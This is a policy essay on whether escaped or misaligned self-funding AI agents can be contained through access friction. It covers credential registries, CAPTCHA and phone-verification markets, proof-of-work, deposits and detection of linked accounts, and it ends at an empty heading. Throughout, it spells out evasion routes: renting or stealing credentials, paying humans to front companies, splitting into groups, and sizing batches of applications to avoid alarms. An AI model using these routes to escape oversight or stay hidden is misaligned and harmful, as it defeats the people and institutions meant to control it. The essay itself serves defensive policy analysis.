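The last premise matters most to the sceptics' case, because it makes the strength of any particular barrier irrelevant. An agent with money could pay people to buy graphics processors in shops, or set up a sham start-up that rents servers in a human founder's name. It could house its machines in ordinary offices or with small hosting companies that ask few questions. If it split itself into dozens of groups with different suppliers and security habits, the police could find one group without learning anything about the rest. Criminal hackers and insurgents have survived this way against well-funded opponents.

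Some sceptics conclude that even agents about as capable as humans would be hard to shut down completely. The more careful sceptics claim only that the last surviving copies would be hard to eliminate. They accept that governments and companies could keep such agents away from most of the world's AI processors, and that the skills needed to survive would not be enough to seize power.

An open route may not give an agent as much as it needs. Suppose its weights take up five terabytes. A server with eight H100s, a common AI chip, has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the agent needs at least eight such servers working together to run one copy at a reasonable speed. A careless host with two spare servers would not be enough. A smaller model would fit, but would probably be less capable. An agent that depends on one large supplier is also easier to shut down than one that uses ten small ones.

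According to the forum post *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, a rogue AI might also earn money legitimately, by freelancing or running a software business, and would then probably be much harder to detect than one that resorted to crime. The post gives no data for this, but it is plausible because satisfied customers, unlike theft victims, have no reason to call the police. Monitoring for fraud would then miss the agent, and intermediaries would have to recognise it from its accounts, payments or use of compute.

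### "Prevalence, not existence"

Qu and colleagues argue that cloud providers, platforms and governments could not prevent all self-funding agents, even by acting together, and that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". They reason that an agent can spread its work over several providers or countries, and that a cryptographic wallet makes it less dependent on any one institution. They do not estimate how far control would reduce the number of agents.

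Some AI policy commentators call self-sustaining agents inevitable. Developers will keep improving the abilities such an agent needs, like completing long tasks and adapting to setbacks, because largely the same abilities make AI agents useful to businesses. An agent with almost any long-term objective has reason to protect its access to money, compute, credentials and copies of itself, because losing them would make the objective harder to achieve. No country can impose good safety training on every developer in the world, and some people may release self-sustaining agents deliberately.

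Even on this view, the cost of compute limits replication. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a frontier language model needs expensive processors and electricity for as long as it operates. People who believe replication is inevitable describe this as its one intrinsic limit and say humans have to create nearly all the others. Competition among agents could push the pay for routine online work down to roughly what an agent needs to keep running, leaving little to spend on new copies. So even if replication is inevitable, the population could be anything from a few agents that barely survive to a vast number.

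Making self-supporting misaligned agents less prevalent can also affect whether any exist. Suppose 1,000 misaligned agents try to become self-supporting, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. On average ten succeed, and at least one almost certainly does. If friction reduces each agent's chance to 0.1%, the average falls to one, and there is a 37% chance that none succeeds. At 0.01%, that chance rises to 90%. Qu and colleagues are right that friction can't guarantee that none succeeds, but if it makes success rare enough, there may be long periods with no self-supporting agent. These figures assume that the agents succeed or fail independently, but agents built on the same model could all exploit the same gap, or all lack one. If each agent's chance stays the same, this makes it more likely that none succeeds, but if one does, many others probably will too.

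Barriers can also give warning before one agent eventually succeeds. If 19 agents fail before the twentieth gets through, companies and governments have had 19 chances to learn how such agents behave, close off their methods and prepare a response. How much they learn depends on the evidence each failure leaves. A cloud company learns almost nothing from a declined payment card, whereas investigators could learn a great deal from a seized server with an agent's notes on it. These lessons may also be less useful against the agent that gets through, because it may be the one least like those that failed.

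Sceptics reply that a few agents may be enough. Qu and colleagues argue that systems which are hard to shut down, pay for themselves and can replicate may have effects out of proportion to their number. They point to early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains, which all looked marginal at first but had lasting effects. These precedents only partly support the argument, because a botnet does most of its damage through the number of machines it controls, and limiting its size limits that damage. If AI agents are similar, friction that halves their number removes about half the harm.

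Friction would help much less against an agent that could cause a catastrophe in a single act, such as attacking a power grid or releasing a dangerous pathogen, because the worst outcome could still happen even if friction cut the number of such agents from ten to one. The disagreement about prevalence is therefore largely about how much harm one agent could do with the compute it can obtain while hiding.

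## The case for making access cheap for accountable agents and costly for others

A cloud company that makes signing up harder for everybody also loses customers it wants. Some writers on AI agents therefore propose letting an agent through quickly if a person or company answers for what it does, and keeping the expense, delay and scrutiny for the rest. They care about how much harder access is for unaccountable agents than for accountable ones, and a company can increase that difference by making access easier for accountable agents as well as by making it harder for others.

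This is selective friction, and it works by drawing honest customers away from the unregistered route. In the earlier example of ten misaligned agents among a million customers, five checks flagged about seven of the agents and 49,000 honest customers. If 99% of the honest customers can show a credential that lets them skip the checks, and none of the agents can, the same checks flag the same seven agents and only about 490 honest customers. A company could review a list that short, or it could use much stricter checks.

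The gain depends on who registers. If a share $q$ of honest customers and a share $s$ of misaligned agents hold credentials, the odds that an unregistered customer is a misaligned agent change by a factor of

$$\frac{1-s}{1-q}$$

If 99% of other agents have credentials ($q$ = 99%) and no misaligned agents do ($s$ = 0), a missing credential multiplies the odds that an agent is misaligned by 100. If half the misaligned agents get credentials, it multiplies the odds by 50, but the half with credentials skip the checks altogether. If misaligned agents register as often as everyone else, the company learns nothing from a missing credential.

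In their August 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson borrow a comparison with shipping from Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center. Maritime law treats a ship without a nationality as suspect for that reason alone. An agent that can't show a registration would likewise be suspect, and every law-abiding provider could refuse it. Each provider that did so would make it harder for agents to stay unregistered.

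### Credentials and who checks them

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an early and deliberately mild proposal, recommends limited experiments with identifiers for agents, mainly where an agent could have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts people. Under this proposal, a payment service might limit how fast an agent without an identifier can make transactions, but should still serve it.

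*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes two things that an agent's identifier could carry. Identity binding authenticates a legal identity, such as a person or a corporation, and links it to an agent or to something the agent did. Certification gives assurance about how the agent behaves. Certification would be more useful against a misaligned agent, but it requires somebody who can reliably tell that an agent is safe. Most of the detailed designs rely on identity binding, which only requires knowing whose agent it is.

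*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, for a new kind of company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. This algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and its public key, a number that anyone can use to check the A-corp's digital signatures. An AI manager would hold the matching private key, which makes the signatures.

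To rent a server, an agent signs its request, and the cloud company checks the signature against the registry. Arbel and colleagues expect this to take 100 to 300 milliseconds and point out that web browsers already verify websites in a similar way. The manager can also issue tokens that give other agents narrower permissions. One copy might get a token to inspect network settings without changing them, and another might get a token to spend up to 100 dollars. The registry could also publish each agent's limits, so that a request exceeding them fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.

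The owner pays to register the A-corp, puts capital into it and accepts liability, which gives the credential its force. Businesses that deal with the A-corp have to install the software, tolerate some delay and turn away customers who won't identify themselves. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough businesses would do this voluntarily, because some would rather not know who their customers are and a few profit from not knowing. They therefore argue for eventually requiring agents to register and businesses to verify them, perhaps with joint liability for a business that fails to check. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

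The registry doesn't exist yet, though parts of the idea have reached government. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who is Delaware's Secretary of State, proposed a legal entity for agents in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026). Werbach also proposes registration in *Agents, Inc*, arguing that law can't work on agents without a way to identify who is responsible and, where money or serious risk is involved, to ensure funds are available to settle disputes.

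Checking whether a customer is an AI agent would serve a different purpose. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a test for websites that want to admit agents but keep out simple scripts, which can flood a service with junk at almost no cost. The customer must answer a question about a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, made by filling a template with random names and values. Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly. Two rule-based scripts, given 100 questions each, got 21 and 4 right. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per test (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write), while the website needed about a third of a millisecond to write a question and mark the answer.

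A customer can use a model to pass the test once and then hand the remaining work to a script. If the website allows $k$ operations per test, the test adds an average of $1{,}647/k$ tokens to each operation, which is 1,647 tokens for one operation per test and fewer than two for a thousand. Xu and Li therefore want websites to decide how often to test together with how much each pass permits, since frequent tests burden honest agents and broad permissions let abusers do more with each pass.

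Even a test before every operation would burden honest and misaligned agents equally. Xu and Li accept that a malicious agent can pass, much as a malicious person can solve a CAPTCHA. In their scoring scheme, an agent gets the full 100 points either for passing the test or for presenting a verified declaration of its identity. A service that wanted to favour accountable agents would have to treat the two separately.

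### What the checks cost honest users

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025), who both work at the firm Fewsats, argue in *Beyond the Sum* that the barriers are already too high. They say online commerce was built to keep software out. Payment companies ask for government identification, a street address and a phone number. Even when an agent could get through, a person usually has to step in, so the agent can no longer work alone. Fraud filters treat rapid payments, or payments from several internet addresses, as suspicious, although an efficient agent might work that way. Typical limits of 100 requests a minute hold agents to near human speed.

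Fees can rule out very small purchases. A seller typically pays 30 cents plus a percentage on each card payment, so if an agent buys ten cents' worth of data, the fee is more than three times the price. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino grant that defences against bots were once necessary. Those defences now also block legitimate agents, and with them the trade that cheap, tireless and easily copied workers could create.

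Some of this is out of date, since by October 2026 Xu and Li could list interfaces for agents from Stripe, PayPal and Shopify. But the complaint about fees is still a reason not to charge everyone more. In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel suggests a small charge on every agent transaction, which would be too low to notice at normal volumes but prohibitive at the volumes required for abuse. However, an honest agent that makes thousands of tiny purchases would also pay the charge on each one.

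Supporters of selective friction can agree with most of *Beyond the Sum* but reject its suggestion that agents generate their own cryptographic keys. Its reason is that some agents may exist for only milliseconds, and no certificate authority could keep up. Such a key can show that two messages came from the same agent, but not who is accountable for it. An A-corp also avoids the speed problem, because the company persists and issues tokens to short-lived copies of an agent.

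Selective friction would make access harder for honest people without documents, since someone with no passport or settled address may be unable to register an agent. It leaves the company with fewer customers to check, but the company can use that shorter list to justify a stricter check. In the example, 10,000 of the 10,010 unregistered customers are honest, so a check that wrongly refuses one in five honest customers would turn away 2,000 people. As more people register, fewer are left to object to how the company treats the rest. *IDs for AI Systems* avoids the worst of this by slowing unregistered agents instead of excluding them, but this makes the barrier weaker.

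Arbel and colleagues say that people acting for themselves would face no new checks. That exemption may be hard to maintain. Cowen and Pearson point out that agents and people can act on each other's behalf, and that an agent may be able to impersonate a person, so rules for agents are hard to enforce unless they also apply to people. A company that had to verify every agent might end up asking all its customers for identification.

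Registered users would also lose some privacy. An A-corp's signatures leave a permanent record of who authorised what. For a personal assistant, that record could include much of its owner's shopping and correspondence. Arbel and colleagues compare the credential to a payment card, which a shop can verify while only the bank knows the holder's name. But they also want the ownership of each A-corp to be public. A shop could then look up the owner in the registry, so the comparison holds only if the registry restricts who can see the names.

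A system for refusing customers can also be used against lawful businesses. Broughel cites Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks from 2013 to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. The department ended it in 2017 after acknowledging the harm to legitimate firms. Broughel still supports enforcement through intermediaries, provided that it targets conduct nobody defends and that the law sets the rules openly.

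### Misaligned agents with valid credentials

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 already had an accountable owner, but this did not prevent the attack. Cowen and Pearson note that OpenAI had both built and deployed the agents, so Hugging Face would have known whom to sue. An agent with a genuine credential can still pursue the wrong ends while working for a real customer.

Cowen and Pearson expect some other agents to steal credentials, pay a person to open accounts, or operate through several companies so that punishing one company achieves little. An agent could also leak its own key on purpose, so that signatures made with it no longer show who acted.

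The usual responses are revocation, which cancels a credential, and spending limits. How well they work depends on how the agent got the credential.

| How the agent gets a credential | Who might notice | What a spending limit does |
|---|---|---|
| It works for a real customer | The customer, if they can tell diverted money from ordinary costs | Caps what the agent can divert |
| It steals a customer's key | The customer, who sees payments they didn't make | Caps the loss until somebody revokes the key |
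| It rents one from a willing owner | Companies it deals with; the owner has been paid to keep quiet | Forces it to rent more credentials to spend more |
| It hires a person to register a company | Companies it deals with, or the registry | Nothing, if the agent can set the limit itself |

The last row shows a weak point in the A-corp. Whoever holds the main key can act for the company and issue tokens to others, so the limits an AI manager sets for its subordinates don't restrain the manager. To restrain the manager, the human owner or the registry would have to set a limit that the manager can't change.

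Revocation matters most for rented credentials, because the price of renting one limits how much more a misaligned agent has to pay than an accountable one. Say an accountable agent pays one dollar a day for access and an unregistered one pays 20. If a misaligned agent can rent a credential for 300 dollars and use it for 60 days, it pays five dollars a day and has no reason to use unregistered access. Raising the price of unregistered access to 50 dollars a day wouldn't affect it. If the registry revokes the credential after ten days, however, renting costs 30 dollars a day, and the agent is better off paying 20 for unregistered access. How quickly the registry finds bad credentials can therefore matter more than how harshly companies treat customers who have none.

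Arbel and colleagues rely on a lack of credentials to limit a copy that an agent makes of its own weights when it escapes. They call such a copy "effectively unbanked". A seller of compute would rather deal with an A-corp, whose contracts a court will enforce. The original agent could pay for the copy's servers out of its own A-corp, but it would then have less to spend on its own goals. This matters only if the agent doesn't count the copy's success as its own. Otherwise, it would see the payment as an investment, and the barrier would be whatever audit the owner carries out.

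Cowen and Pearson also consider agents that no longer have an owner. Such an agent might register by posting capital that a court could seize, or by buying insurance. But to post capital, it must already have earned money outside the system, which shows that it can survive there. Cowen and Pearson still expect most such agents to register, because an agent can't safely use money held outside the system to buy property or enforce a contract. They don't expect an agent with a reason to hide to do so, and conclude that registration mainly catches "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with".

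Broughel answers that criminals also evade identity checks at banks, using forged documents and shell companies, but regulators keep the checks because they improve behaviour at the margin. With selective friction, part of that improvement would come from honest agents registering, which would leave investigators fewer customers to examine. This benefit would be small if few honest users registered, and Broughel concedes that selective friction would have little effect on agents that do not need lawful suppliers.

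## Whether higher prices stop an agent whose labour is cheap

Cheap labour doesn't lower the price of a deposit or a SIM card, so how much prices hold an agent back depends on what it has to buy from other people and how long each purchase lasts. Suppose an agent earns its living through one account on a freelance marketplace. Applied to that account, the self-funding condition of Qu and colleagues becomes

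$$(R - C)\,T > K$$

where $R$ is the agent's daily revenue, $C$ is its daily running cost, $T$ is account life in days and $K$ is entry cost.

Suppose the agent earns 5 dollars a day after running costs (an invented figure). If its accounts last ten days, it can pay up to 50 dollars for each one. If they last two days, it can pay only 10. A new check that adds 50 cents to the cost of opening an account takes the agent less than two and a half hours to earn back. In this example, a barrier that costs cents therefore matters little unless accounts also stop working within hours.

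An agent with little money can fail even if its accounts are profitable on average. Suppose an account costs 40 dollars and earns 5 dollars a day, and half of all accounts last one day while the rest last 19. The average account then lasts ten days and brings in 50 dollars. But an agent that starts with 50 dollars and gets a one-day account is left with 15, which isn't enough to buy another. Entry costs are therefore hardest on an agent that has just escaped and has no savings.

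### Puzzles solved for a tenth of a cent

An attacker needs only labour to get past a CAPTCHA, and people have sold that labour online since at least 2006. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the trade as customers and as workers. They picked eight services that charged between 1 and 20 dollars per thousand solutions, and between September 2009 and February 2010 they sent each one a CAPTCHA from a popular website every five minutes. The median answer took 14 seconds, and all but one of the services got 86% to 89% right.

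Advertised wages in the trade fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to about $1.50 in mid-2008 and $0.75 by 2010, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam.

This market limits what a CAPTCHA can cost an AI agent. If the agent can't solve a puzzle itself, it can pay a person a tenth of a cent to solve it. A new kind of puzzle helps only briefly. In December 2009 Microsoft began asking visitors to one of its sites to tell cats from dogs. Five weeks later one service was selling solutions for 4 dollars per thousand, twice its usual price.

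Software did worse than people because websites changed their puzzles long before a program could recover its cost, which bears on the sceptics' premise about shared methods. Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a program to solve one type of CAPTCHA cost 10,000 dollars to write and succeeded 30% of the time. It would need over 65 million uses to become cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs. The owner of one solving service, who had tried such programs, called them "a big waste of time". A general model that can read an unfamiliar puzzle without new code would make changing the puzzles a weaker defence.

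Motoyama and colleagues still think CAPTCHAs are useful, because they judge them by the attacker's profit. They cite an estimate that each spam message for medicines earned about a thousandth of a cent. If solving a CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent, a spammer must send about 100 messages from a new email account to break even, and loses money if the email company closes the account sooner. Motoyama and colleagues recommend relying on CAPTCHAs up to the break-even point and then adding more expensive checks, so that most honest users never meet them.

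The agent with a 5-dollar surplus needs about 17 seconds to cover the same tenth of a cent. Barriers at this price stop activities that earn almost nothing per account, like bulk spam, but not better-paid work.

### Phone numbers

Many companies text a code to a new customer's phone, so whoever opens an account needs a working number. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues measured how much this added to the price of a Google account. They found 14 sellers and bought 2,217 accounts from seven of them, for $85 to $500 per thousand. Every account worked on arrival. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as accounts without a verified number.

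Google disabled 68% of the purchased accounts within a month. If it disables accounts at a constant rate, they last about 26 days on average. An agent clearing 5 dollars a day would earn about 130 dollars in that time from an account that cost it 50 cents at most. Google would have had to close even the most expensive of these accounts within about two and a half hours to make it unprofitable. An account in heavy use might draw attention sooner than one researchers bought to study, but 26 days is about 250 times as long as two and a half hours.

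During the study the price of Google accounts fell by 30% to 40%. Thomas and colleagues found that sellers had discovered free internet phone services. A seller could solve one CAPTCHA to get a free number, use it to claim five more numbers from Google Voice, and register five accounts on each of those, for a total of 25 accounts. People were solving CAPTCHAs for 70 cents per thousand at the time, so passing the phone check cost about three thousandths of a cent per account. Between October and January this trick accounted for 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

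In January Google blocked the free phone numbers that anyone could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also limited other known internet numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to verifying one account each. Account prices returned to their earlier level. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), the published version of the study, reports only a correlation between the free numbers and the fall in price, and it had no comparison group. But when the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, the share verified through the main American supplier of internet numbers had dropped from 80% to 12%. Some sellers had moved to internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before.

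So a platform that tightens its checks can push the price back up. But the fall and recovery came to no more than about 6 cents an account, because sellers who charged more than 150 dollars per thousand accounts had kept their prices steady throughout. That amount matters to a wholesaler of fake accounts, but the agent in the example earns it as surplus in 17 minutes.

Another finding suggests that phone checks would work better if platforms repeated them. Sellers typically had access to a number for less than an hour, while honest users kept theirs for a month or more. If a platform texted a second code a week later, most honest users could type it in, but many of the purchased accounts would probably be locked out. Entry would still cost a few cents, but those accounts would last only a week.

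Phone verification was still cheap a decade later. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index of what vendors charge to receive a verification text for more than 500 platforms, using prices from four large vendors at a time. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of 26 cents with an American number, 10 cents with a British one and 8 cents with a Russian one. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

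The list of platforms includes some that an escaped agent would want to use. COTSI's *Methodology*, which describes how the Cambridge team compiles the index, reports that vendors sell verifications for Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. But each verification is only one text message. A cloud company may also require a payment card, and a bank may require a passport, so the index gives only part of the cost of opening an account with them.

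Failed attempts can also raise the price. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Physical SIM cards did better than virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise. If a vendor charged for failures, a 26-cent verification would cost about 1.24 dollars at a 21% success rate and 29 cents at 90%.

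The next table converts these prices into the time the example agent would need to earn them back.

| Purchase | Period | Price each | Time to earn it back at 5 dollars a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA solution | 2009–10 | 0.1 to 2 cents | 17 seconds to 6 minutes | Motoyama and colleagues |
| Phone-verified Google account | Published 2014 | 8.5 to 50 cents | 24 minutes to 2.4 hours | Thomas and colleagues |
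| Text verification, American number | 2024–25 | 26 cents | 75 minutes | University of Cambridge |
| Text verification for WhatsApp, global average | 2024–25 | 1.02 dollars | 5 hours | University of Cambridge |
| Text verification, Japanese number | 2024–25 | 4.93 dollars | Just under 24 hours | University of Cambridge |

None of these would stop an agent whose accounts last a week. But cheap labour weakens a barrier that takes work to pass much faster than one that uses up a SIM card. The wage for solving CAPTCHAs fell by more than 90% in three years. Receiving a verification text cost about 20 cents when Thomas and colleagues looked, and 26 cents with an American number in 2025. These two prices come from different sellers and mixes of countries, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no similar fall.

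Japan's price is about 60 times Russia's, which suggests that governments can make a phone number expensive. The high price protects only services that require a Japanese number, because buyers can otherwise choose a cheaper country. The Cambridge researchers found a similar pattern around 61 national elections. Prices for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see which country a number comes from, rose beforehand by an average of 15% and 12% respectively. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered abroad works just as well.

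### Charging everyone in computing time

A service can also require a customer's computer to do some work before it accepts a request. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this for email in 1992. The best-known version, Hashcash, makes the sender's computer try numbers until a scrambling function turns the number, the recipient's address and the date into a string that starts with enough zeros. Finding such a number takes many attempts, while checking it takes one. The idea was that someone sending a few emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer sending millions would need more processors than they had.

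Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spam, first for a spammer who buys computers. One machine cost at most a dollar a day to own and run, so a spammer earning 0.005 cents per message needed to send 20,000 messages a day to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per message would limit the machine to about that number, leaving no profit. But if puzzles made spam scarce, its price might return to an earlier level of 0.1 cents, which advertisers with high margins could afford. If the spammer were allowed a dollar's daily profit per machine, the limit would then be 2,000 messages a day, which would require a puzzle of about 43 seconds.

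Next they considered a spammer who hijacks other people's computers. If the spammer controlled a million machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email meant limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, or one every 346 seconds.

Apart from mailing lists, the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, which was within both limits, but some honest people sent far more. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. After an allowance for slow machines, the looser limit would have stopped 0.62% of customers from sending their usual email, and the stricter one 1.56%. When messages were counted by the hour, the figures rose to 5% and 13%, because many people switch on a computer and send everything at once, while a spammer's machines work around the clock.

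A uniform charge works only if it is more than the attacker gains from each act and less than an honest user can bear. In 2004 almost no charge met both conditions, because spammers had faster or stolen machines while honest senders used whatever computer they had. Clayton repeated the argument in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (2018), writing that a puzzle easy enough for honest users stops only spam with low profit margins.

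The problem looks similar for AI agents. At the running cost of about a dollar an hour mentioned earlier, a sign-up puzzle that needs 346 seconds of processing would cost an agent roughly 10 cents. A person with an ordinary laptop would wait nearly six minutes, and someone with an old phone might wait much longer. Some websites now set such puzzles for AI programs that copy their pages, but they keep the puzzles very quick to solve to avoid annoying visitors. Each puzzle takes about 65,000 attempts, so a single processor that makes two million attempts a second could gain access to 11,500 such sites in about six minutes.

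Adam Back, who invented Hashcash, objected that the calculation left out schemes that require proof of work only for a sender's first message to a new recipient. Laurie replied in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that such schemes might well change the numbers but would add many complications.

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, kept Laurie and Clayton's estimates but made the puzzle's difficulty depend on the sender's record. In their simulation, a sender in good standing solves a 10-second puzzle for each message. Once a filter flags a message as spam, the sender has to solve a 350-second puzzle for each of the next 14 messages. With a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message, while honest senders spent an average of 52 seconds.

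That is slightly more than the 50 seconds that Liu and Camp elsewhere give as the most an honest sender can tolerate. A mail company with a filter that accurate could also just delete the spam, but their design works with a much weaker one. If the filter catches only 30% of spam, the chance that it caught none of a spammer's last 14 messages is $0.7^{14}$, or about 0.7%, so the spammer still has to do the longer computation almost every time. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, honest senders have to do the longer computation for about 13% of their messages, and if it flags 2%, for about 25%.

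Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* similarly proposes setting puzzles only for messages that a filter suspects. Both replies accept that setting the same puzzle for every sender fails, and they turn the puzzle into a penalty for looking suspicious. This resembles selective friction, and it likewise depends on telling legitimate senders from spammers.

Liu and Camp also mention asking senders to post a bond. A refundable deposit may be the best way to raise the entry cost for an agent without raising it much for everyone else. Suppose a marketplace takes a 50-dollar deposit from each new seller and keeps the money if it closes the account for abuse. An honest seller who could otherwise earn 5% interest on the money loses 2.50 dollars a year. An agent whose accounts last two days loses 50 dollars every two days, five times its surplus. Honest people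 who can't spare 50 dollars would still be shut out.

### What agents earn

All these comparisons depend on the 5-dollar surplus, and there is little evidence about the real figure. The blogging agent mentioned earlier would have had a surplus close to this, with about 29 dollars a day in revenue and 24 dollars in costs for a model from another company. Because the margin is so narrow, it is sensitive to small changes in costs and prices. If running costs fell by a third, the surplus would nearly triple, and the agent could pay about 126 dollars for a ten-day account instead of 46. If customers paid a sixth less for the work, it would have almost no surplus. Cheaper models could both reduce running costs and lower what customers pay, because honest agents would compete for the same jobs.

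For larger jobs, the success rate matters as much as the price of computing. If each attempt costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $q$, a completed job costs the agent $k/q$ on average. An old score on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects include 3D animation, game development and architectural design, was 2.5%. At that success rate and an assumed cost of 3 dollars per attempt, each finished project would cost 120 dollars on average, compared with 12 dollars at a success rate of 25%.

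Failures also shorten the life of an account. At a success rate of 2.5%, an agent disappoints 39 clients for each one it satisfies, and a marketplace is likely to suspend the account long before the fortieth job. A more reliable agent spends less per finished job and keeps its accounts longer, so higher entry costs will hold back weak agents much more than strong ones.

Qu and colleagues say evidence is lacking because most benchmarks give an agent one isolated task at a time, while an agent that had to support itself would work continuously across several services. Pay for a given kind of task can fall, and a profitable routine can become obsolete. Other people can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in text the agent reads, to trick it into sending them its money. Each of these would reduce the agent's surplus, and testing tasks separately misses most of them.

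### Agents that can run at a loss

An agent that steals its computing time has almost no running cost. If it earned as much as the blogging agent, it could pay about 286 dollars for a ten-day account. An account price meant to deter it would then have to be about six times as high to have the same effect.

An agent with savings and no interest in profit can operate at a loss for a while. Suppose it has 10,000 dollars, no income and running costs of 24 dollars a day, and it needs a 50-cent account every two days. Its money lasts about 412 days. If the price of an account rises twentyfold, to 10 dollars, it still lasts about 345 days. Servers take most of the budget, so account prices barely matter unless the agent needs many accounts at once or loses them within hours.

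Market studies have measured entry costs and, less often, account life. Finding out whether prices stop agents would require measuring both, along with revenue and running costs, for the same agents. A freelance marketplace could recruit a few hundred research agents, with their owners' consent, and randomly assign them deposits of 1, 10 or 50 dollars and a first review after one day, one week or one month. Researchers would record each agent's income, its spending (including failed attempts), the full price of each account and the day the marketplace closed it. They would also count the honest newcomers who gave up under each arrangement. The aim would be to find where $(R-C)T/K$ falls below one, so that agents can no longer pay for replacement accounts out of their earnings. If capable agents could still pay with a 50-dollar deposit and a review after one day, the sceptics would be right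 that prices honest customers will tolerate can't stop them.

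## Whether parallel attempts defeat a barrier or expose the agent

Suppose an agent can afford 300 forged passports and sends 300 applications to one cloud company on the same afternoon. Each application has a 1% chance of getting an account and a 1% chance of raising an alarm, and otherwise leads nowhere. The chance that at least one gets an account is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The chance of at least one alarm is also about 95%.

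Now suppose the agent applies one at a time and the company stops it at the first alarm. If $p$ is the chance of getting an account on each attempt and $d$ the chance of an alarm, the agent's overall chance $S$ of getting an account first satisfies

$$S = p + (1-p-d)\,S, \quad\text{so}\quad S = \frac{p}{p+d}$$

With $p$ and $d$ both at 1%, that is one half.

| Outcome | 300 at once | Up to 300, one at a time |
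|---|---|---|
| Account, no alarm | 4.7% | 49.9% |
| Account and alarm | 90.4% | 0% |
| Alarm, no account | 4.7% | 49.9% |
| Neither | 0.2% | 0.2% |

An agent that applies for accounts one at a time will either get one or set off an alarm, while an agent that submits 300 applications at once will usually do both. Which approach is better for the agent depends on how much of the account's value it keeps after an alarm. When $p$ and $d$ are equal, applying all at once is better only if the agent keeps more than half of that value on average. It will probably keep nearly all of the value if it needs the account for only ten minutes to copy a file, but very little if it wants to earn money with the account for a month and the company reacts within a day.

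Better alarms therefore do little against a large batch unless somebody acts on them. If the company doubles $d$ to 2%, the one-at-a-time agent's chance of success falls from a half to a third, but the batch still has a 95% chance of getting at least one account. An agent that has to stay unnoticed should avoid large batches. With $d$ at 1%, its best batch is about 69 applications, which gives it a 25% chance of getting an account without an alarm, half its chance when applying one at a time.

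Batches also cost money. An agent that clears 5 dollars a day would need 600 days of earnings to pay for 300 applications at 10 dollars each.

### When copies fail together

The 95% figures assume that applications succeed or fail independently, but applications from copies of one model may not. Suppose the model beats the checks half the time at 2% of companies and never at the rest. The average chance per application is still 1%, but 300 applications to one randomly chosen company have only a 2% chance of getting any account. If the alarms are still independent, the chance of at least one alarm remains 95%. The agent would do better to send one application to each of 300 companies, since a few would probably have weak checks. It would also escape the consequences of an alarm unless the company that raised it warned the others.

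Copies can also pass on a method that works. Suppose the first success raises every other copy's chance of opening an account from 1% to 50%. The agent needs about 100 attempts on average to find the method, and the next 200 attempts yield about 100 accounts. But those accounts were all opened the same way, which could let the company find all of them from any one. If it can, and each account has a 1% chance per week of being flagged, the whole set survives a week with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the company couldn't link them, the agent would lose about one account a week.

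### One customer with many names

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analyses networks in which no central authority vouches for anyone's identity. Members can test newcomers by giving each one a computing task. If everyone must do the task at the same time, an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can maintain ten identities. If the tests come at different times, the attacker can reuse the same processors for each test and create an unlimited number of identities.

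A cloud company is better placed than the members of such a network because it can check passports, but forged passports recreate the problem. The company can then look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or internet address, similar documents, or the same actions at the same times. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a system used at Facebook and Instagram that grouped accounts that kept doing similar things at around the same time. Within a month it had uncovered more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns.

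To avoid being grouped, an agent has to pay for separate identities and spread its copies' actions over weeks, which loses much of the speed gained by running them in parallel. Honest customers also share traits. For example, students in one dormitory may use the same internet address and all sign up in the first week of term, so a company that suspends whole groups on weak evidence will lock out many of them.

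### The attack on Hugging Face

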